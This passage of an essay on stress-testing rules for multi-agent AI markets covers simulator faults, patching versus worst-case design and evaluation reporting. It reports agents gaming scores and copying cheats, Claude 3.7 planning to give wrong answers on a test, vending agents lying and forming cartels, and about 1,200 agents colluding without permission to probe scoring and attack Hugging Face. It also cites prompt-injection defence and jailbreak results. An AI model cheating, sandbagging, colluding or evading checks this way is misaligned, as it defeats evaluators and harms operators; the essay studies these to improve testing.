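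That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the strict market also had more opportunists, an extra hostile agent and larger harms. Equal toxicity could mean that the rules did nothing, or that they offset a worse population. Experiments that changed one setting at a time within the strict market are more informative.

| Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax raised from 0 to 30% | 0.294 → 0.313 | 136 → 72 |
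| Audits raised from none to half of interactions | 0.299 → 0.300 | 112 → 107 |
| Suspension threshold cut from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 → 0.300 | 147 → 109 |
| Suspension threshold cut from 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 → 0.335 | 109 → 38 |

The suspension rule freezes an agent whose recent toxicity exceeds the threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 reduced harm a little but also reduced the market's welfare by about a quarter. Lowering it further made both worse, possibly because the rule also froze agents that had done little wrong. The tax and the audits did not reduce harm.

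The main reason is that these agents followed scripts and could not respond to a penalty. When Aiersilan and Savitt charged agents for the harm they caused, welfare fell steadily from 262 with no charge to −68 with the full charge, while toxicity stayed at 0.315. Part of that fall comes from how welfare is calculated, because the figure appears to omit harm that no agent is charged for. A simulation like this can measure how much a rule lowers welfare, but not whether it deters anyone.

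Agents that adapt can make a rule perform better or worse. In a separate simulation, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the charge with an acceptance threshold that adjusted over time, and toxicity fell by 34% while welfare rose by 137%. Welfare also recovered when agents could improve their work after a rejection. So a rule that looks useless when behaviour is fixed may work well once honest agents can respond to it.

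Dishonest agents can respond to a patch too. One scenario included "threshold dancers", scripted to stay just below the level that triggers suspension. Of the seven scenarios, it had the highest toxicity (0.353) but also the highest welfare. In another experiment, an agent cut its costs by 98% by letting its quality decline while still passing every pass-or-fail check. A learning adversary would probably discover both tricks. The retest therefore needs both honest and dishonest agents that can adapt, or it will misjudge both the benefits and the drawbacks of a patch.

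### Patching or designing for the worst case

A designer can keep patching exploits as testers find them, or limit what any adversary could gain, even by methods nobody has thought of. The best argument for the second approach is that the attacker can adapt to each patch. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, makes this point about filters that look for malicious text. A developer can train a filter on the benchmark's attacks, but the attacker then searches for whatever the new filter misses.

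*Position* (2025) describes the same cycle in earlier machine learning research, where each defence countered one kind of attack and another kind then broke it. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known defences for language models. The defensive rules that bargaining agents drew from their own losses may also fail against other kinds of attack.

The strongest defences in AutoDojo's tests restricted where the details of an agent's action could come from, rather than trying to recognise attacks. For example, one might accept a payee's account number only from the user, never from a web page. In the expense example, the company could stop reimbursing employees and pay suppliers directly. A cheat would then gain no money by splitting a claim or opening another account.

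Kumar and colleagues tried a structural change of this kind in their grid game. They cut the success rate of attacks by a single agent from 25% to 5% and set it at 60% for attacks with an ally next to the target. Blue's constitution stayed the same, and Red's average score fell from 0.27 below Blue's to 0.66 below. But Red's search used only two games per candidate, the setting at which it had regressed before, so Red might learn to coordinate with a better search.

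The argument for patching is that a patch can target one exploit and leave most honest agents alone, while a rule that blocks every conceivable attack may also block useful trade. In tests of defences against prompt injection, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found that very low attack rates often came with fewer completed tasks. Worst-case guarantees also depend on the threat model. A certificate for an auction covers only the bids and bidders it assumes, and paying suppliers directly does not stop an employee who secretly owns the supplier.

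Repeated patching can also protect against attacks that were not part of the training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending language model together, then tested the defender with three established jailbreak methods that adapt to their target. One method's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and another's fell from 48.8% to 10.0%. The third, which adds strings of characters that no person would write, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%.

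The choice depends largely on whether finding the next exploit costs more than it earns. Suppose a new search costs 5,000 and the patched expense rule still allows a gain of 200. A single agent acting alone would lose money by searching, so patching is enough. If a thousand agents can copy the exploit before anyone notices, it earns 200,000, and even a tenfold increase in the search cost would not deter the first agent. The company could cap the loss, however many agents copied the exploit, by limiting the total it pays out without an audit. It could then keep patching individual exploits below that limit.

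## From the simulation to real agent populations

An exploit found in a simulation will work in a real market only if the market shares whatever made it possible. That could be the rule, the agents playing under it, the simulator or the scoring. Suppose a language model now does the auditing in the expense example. An adversary could then find an exploit of each kind:

| Source | Exploit | Change that stops it |
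|---|---|---|
| Rule | Split a false claim of 150 into two claims of 75 | Audit each account's total |
| Agents | Tell a gullible auditor that a manager has already approved the claim | Use a different model as the auditor |
| Simulator | File at midnight, when a bug makes the program skip the audit | Run the test in a second, separately written program |
| Scoring | File one claim many times, because the score counts approvals instead of payments | Count the money the company loses |

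To find the source, the tester changes one of the four, keeps the other three fixed and replays the exploit. If the exploit stops working, it depended on whatever changed. An exploit that still works with a different auditor, a different program and a different score probably comes from the rule, and the company should expect to see it in real use. The company learns nothing about its rule from the midnight exploit.

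A replayed attack can fail for trivial reasons, though. Most of Jain and colleagues' successful attacks failed when used against a different model, but every model was vulnerable to some attacks written for it. A tester should therefore train a new adversary after each change, as after a repair.

Some exploits depend on both the market's rules and its traders' behavior. Spoofing, for example, fails if traders ignore the order book, and it gets harder if the exchange hides part of the book. The exchange controls only the rules, so it should treat spoofing as a fault in them.

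### Physics bugs in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes and ramps that the agents could move and lock in place. The researchers rewarded the agents only for hiding or finding, not for using these objects, but the hiders still learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to use the ramps to climb over the walls.

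The agents also found faults in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes these along with 25 other cases of surprising AI behaviour. In an early version, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. The researchers added a boundary and a penalty for leaving. Later, seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter, because the physics engine let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall.

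Box surfing would not work with real boxes, but building a shelter would. A tester could keep the game and replace the physics engine to see which strategies still work. *AgentGarten* (2026) did something similar with a pretrained agent, which played a one-against-one version and saw the world only through images generated by a neural network. Strategies like the main ones from 2019 appeared again, which suggests that they depend on the game rather than the physics engine. The comparison is loose, because the agent, the number of players and the view all changed as well, and the pretrained agent may have been trained on descriptions of the original experiment.

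Economic simulators determine details such as how quickly orders arrive and whether two payments can settle at the same moment. If the simulator is a trained model, like the one that simulated the institutions in SocioHack, its errors are harder to find because nobody wrote them. Dharna and colleagues warn that a learned simulator's blind spots become "new laws of physics" for an agent to exploit.

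Dharna and colleagues treat faults in the scoring separately, and one of their cases shows how changing a single element can identify the source of a fault. A programmer rewarded an agent playing *Pokémon Red* for seeing new screens, hoping it would explore. Instead, it stayed in the starting town near some animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly different screens. The programmer then changed only the scoring, raising the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new. The agent began to explore the rest of the map, which showed that the fault was in the scoring.

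### Realism in simulated markets

Researchers usually judge a simulated stock market by whether it produces the same statistics as a real one. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) collects these statistics. In real markets, for example, extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve would predict, turbulent periods cluster together, and trading is heaviest at the start and end of the day.

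The study compared real data with two simulated markets of 100 traders each. In the first, no trader looked at the order book. In the second, half the traders ignored it, and the rest followed price trends or learned from recent orders, except for one that acted as a market maker. Both markets produced extreme price changes, and the second was generally closer to the real data. But in both, successive price changes were more closely related than in the real data, and trading in the second market was lightest at the start and end of the day, when real trading is heaviest.

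Even a simulation that matched real market statistics perfectly would not show how the market responds to a new strategy. Vyetrenko and colleagues cite research in which traders who placed orders at random reproduced several features of real prices, so very different populations can produce the same statistics. Spoofing works only on traders who follow the order book, so a tester who checked only the statistics could reach opposite conclusions about the same exchange rule, depending on whether the simulated traders followed the order book or placed orders at random.

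One of the collected measures does concern responses. For each short period, it compares the volume of buy orders, *B*, with the volume of sell orders, *S*:

imbalance = |*B* − *S*| / (*B* + *S*)

If traders place orders to buy 700 shares and sell 300, the imbalance is 400/1,000, or 0.4. Researchers measure how far the real price moves on average at each level of imbalance, and check whether the simulated price moves as far. But this average comes from past orders, and a spoofer succeeds by placing unusual ones. Replaying historical orders is even worse, because those orders can't respond to the spoofer at all.

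A better check would use a real rule change that the simulator's builders did not use to tune it, such as a change in an exchange's tick size. The tester would make the same change in the simulation and compare the simulated traders' response with what real traders did. This would test how well the simulator handles a change it was not tuned on, though it would not prove that the simulator predicts responses to an exploit.

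Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* that most simulations with language models keep the tasks and rules fixed, so agents and their surroundings can't reshape each other. The paper presents no experiments, but Aiersilan and Savitt's results support the point, since some of their rules looked much better once agents could adapt.

Data on individual participants would also help testers model what each kind of agent does instead of guessing from totals. Stock exchanges rarely publish such data, but public blockchains do. Agent ratings recorded on these blockchains showed signs of fake reviewers, a threat that Agent Bazaar's simulated market had left out.

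### The same models in mixed company

A realistic simulator can still give misleading results if the tester fills it with the wrong agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents and the same roles, starting resources and rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. Agents could vote on new rules, and died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them.

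The violation rates are percentages of all the actions taken by each model's agents.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations in its own town (%) | Violations in the mixed town (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Grok's agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town. At the rate seen in their own town, they would have committed about 105. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. Less retaliation could also explain it, since an agent has more reason to hit back when its neighbours are violent.

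The other differences are too small to mean much. Claude's 0.04% comes from three violations. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates from 0.6% to 7.8%, a much wider gap than the one between the two towns. Even the Grok result comes from only three agents in one run, and Grok's own town died out within four days. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same general outcomes, but they report figures from one run of each and warn against using them to rank models.

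The result is still a good reason not to estimate losses in a mixed market by averaging results from single-model markets. A tester should run the exploit in several mixtures of models, including the one the real market is likely to have.

The choice of score also changed which town looked best. Claude's town had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and needed help when the town's ledger showed that it had some left. A tester who counted only thefts, assaults and arson would have missed these lies. Counting every deception that an automated judge flagged would also have been misleading, because the records confirmed only 12 of the 28 it flagged in the mixed town.

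Agents can also change when a developer trains a new version. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a simulated vending business in which Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left both out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8, the misconduct disappeared, so it came from the agents rather than the simulation's rules.

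TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182 in a vending simulation. The article cautions that the model might not do the same in a live business. Either way, a test result that depends on how the agents behave may be out of date as soon as an operator installs a new model.

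### Honest agents that start to cheat

Many simulations fix the number of honest agents before the test begins. Vaid let this number change in 12 networks of 256 coding agents, all running the same model. For five rounds, the agents worked on a problem with a faulty test, and each could see the latest code from six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. The other 191 could cheat or submit honest code, and no submission was labelled as accepted.

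On the first problem, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

That gap probably overstates the influence of neighbours, because Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random. An agent that cheats on its own initiative also ends up with cheating neighbours if they copy it. The spread also depended on the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions from free agents was a cheat. The experiments in which Vaid changed only what agents saw in a shared record are better evidence that agents copy cheats.

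A fixed honest majority is a poor assumption, particularly when testing rules that rely on one. Suppose a panel of three randomly chosen agents decides by majority vote whether an expense claim is genuine. If 1% of agents cheat, cheats will hold a majority on about 3 panels in 10,000. If 30% cheat, that rises to about 2,160 in 10,000, so a 30-fold increase in cheats gives them control of more than 700 times as many panels. A tester who kept the share of cheats at 1% would conclude that the panels were safe.

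The wording of a rule can also start the cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents started with an empty record, so they had nobody to copy. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. The agents given the sentence worked alone and the others worked in teams, but agents working alone without the sentence had also cheated only 7% of the time, so the sentence was probably responsible.

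The order of events also matters. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted, and 82% did if it had. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An audit rule that approves claims at once and checks them later may therefore look much better in a simulation whose agents can't see one another's approvals than it would among agents that can.

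However, Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found the spread of ideas between agents easy to contain, but suspects that this partly reflects the difficulty of simulating realistic spread. A tester can avoid assuming that spread is easy or hard to contain by letting the honest agents see what others do and earn, and choose whether to copy it.

### Agents that recognise a test

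Agents may also behave better in a simulation than they would outside it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of systems that behaved differently when tested. In the best-known example, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

Nobody has to program such behaviour. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to eliminate fast replicators by measuring replication during test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. This happened without any plan to deceive, because the test removed only organisms that replicated quickly during the episodes. A developer who discards every agent that cheats in a simulation could likewise end up with agents that cheat only outside it.

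Kovařík and colleagues use the example of a coding assistant to show how much an AI's ability to distinguish tests from real work can weaken a test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant is untrustworthy, in which case it puts a security flaw in 1% of its work. It then passes 1,000 tests without a flaw. If it can't tell the difference between tests and real work, the chance that it is untrustworthy falls to less than 1 in 20,000, because an untrustworthy assistant would almost certainly have failed at least one test.

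If the assistant behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise provide any evidence:

| Tests it does not recognise | Chance that it is untrustworthy after passing all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 0 | 50% |

Realistic tests don't remove the problem entirely, because an assistant that can't recognise them can still cheat less often. Suppose it will get 10,000 real tasks if it passes, and it puts a flaw in each piece of work with probability *p*. The expected number of flaws in real use is:

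10,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^1000

This is largest when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it will produce about ten flaws in real use.

An adversary trained for profit is less likely to hide its behaviour, because the search rewards it for cheating during the test. The agents around it are a greater concern. Auditors, for example, may be unusually careful because they suspect an evaluation. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Claude 3.7 recognised that it was taking a test and planned to give some wrong answers to avoid seeming too capable. It then decided that the test might be about its ethics and answered correctly.

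A tester can check for this by changing only the details that could reveal a test, such as invented company names or suspiciously round sums, and seeing whether the agents' behaviour changes. The check may need repeating as agents improve. Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar contest in computer security, where viruses are designed to recognise decoy computers and antivirus companies respond by making the decoys more convincing.

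### Agents that cooperated to study their scoring

METR, an independent evaluator, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concludes that their main motive was apparently to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

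A stress test that scored each agent separately would have missed this behaviour, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testers should therefore include adversaries that share information and earn a joint reward.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring would check how they had reached their answers, and they put a lot of work into getting past that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented one. Agents respond to the rule they think they face, so a simulation that gives every agent the exact rule may be a poor guide to a market in which agents have to guess the rule. A tester could run the simulation again with agents that have incomplete or false information.

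The case doesn't show how readily such behaviour spreads. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that took part were a minority. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to discover the others unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Vaid's coding agents also faced a test that honest work could not pass. After seeing six honest teammates fail it, 14% of them cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. A simulation in which honest work always succeeds may therefore leave out one of the main triggers for cheating.

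### What a stress-test report should disclose

Others can judge how far a result applies only if they know what the tester held fixed. A report should include the exact text of the rule and everything the agents learned about it, since a single sentence made a large difference in Vaid's experiments. It should also list the agents' models and versions, their instructions, the number of each kind of agent, and whether they could learn from or copy one another.

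The description of the simulator should cover the real data its builders compared it with and the comparisons it failed. It should also list any bugs that the adversary found and the tester then fixed, because a simulator that has needed several repairs probably has more faults. Readers also need the scoring formula and the error rate of any automated judge. Vaid reports that in the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions flagged by a cheat-detecting program were cheats. After revision, the figure was above 99%.

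The results should include every attempt to change one element and keep the rest fixed. For claim-splitting with one account, a report might state that the adversary gained 150 with either of two auditing models and 150 in a second program. Once the company audited account totals, the adversary gained nothing by replaying its old strategy and 100 after a fresh search. A reader could tell from these figures that the weakness was in the rule and that the repair had only partly worked.

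A tester who tries many changes could publish only those that gave convenient results. To prevent this, Vaid set out the sample size, main outcome and analysis of each experiment in a written protocol beforehand, and dated any later amendments. A similar protocol for tests with adversaries could also cover the adversary's search budget and the number of training runs, including those that failed.

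METR discloses that OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account. METR says it took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its data lacked some of the agents' activity, and that it relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the rest.

Publishing a working exploit lets others replay it but also use it. A tester can instead publish the size of the gain and a general description, and give the full record to the rule's designer and an outside reviewer. Akkil and colleagues released their agents' instructions, settings and logs, which is reasonable for a study with no exploit to protect. They point out that even so, nobody will be able to repeat the study exactly once the companies retire the models. A report should therefore give the date of the test and name the changes that would call for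 a new one, such as a different model, cheaper accounts or access to a shared record that agents could not read before.
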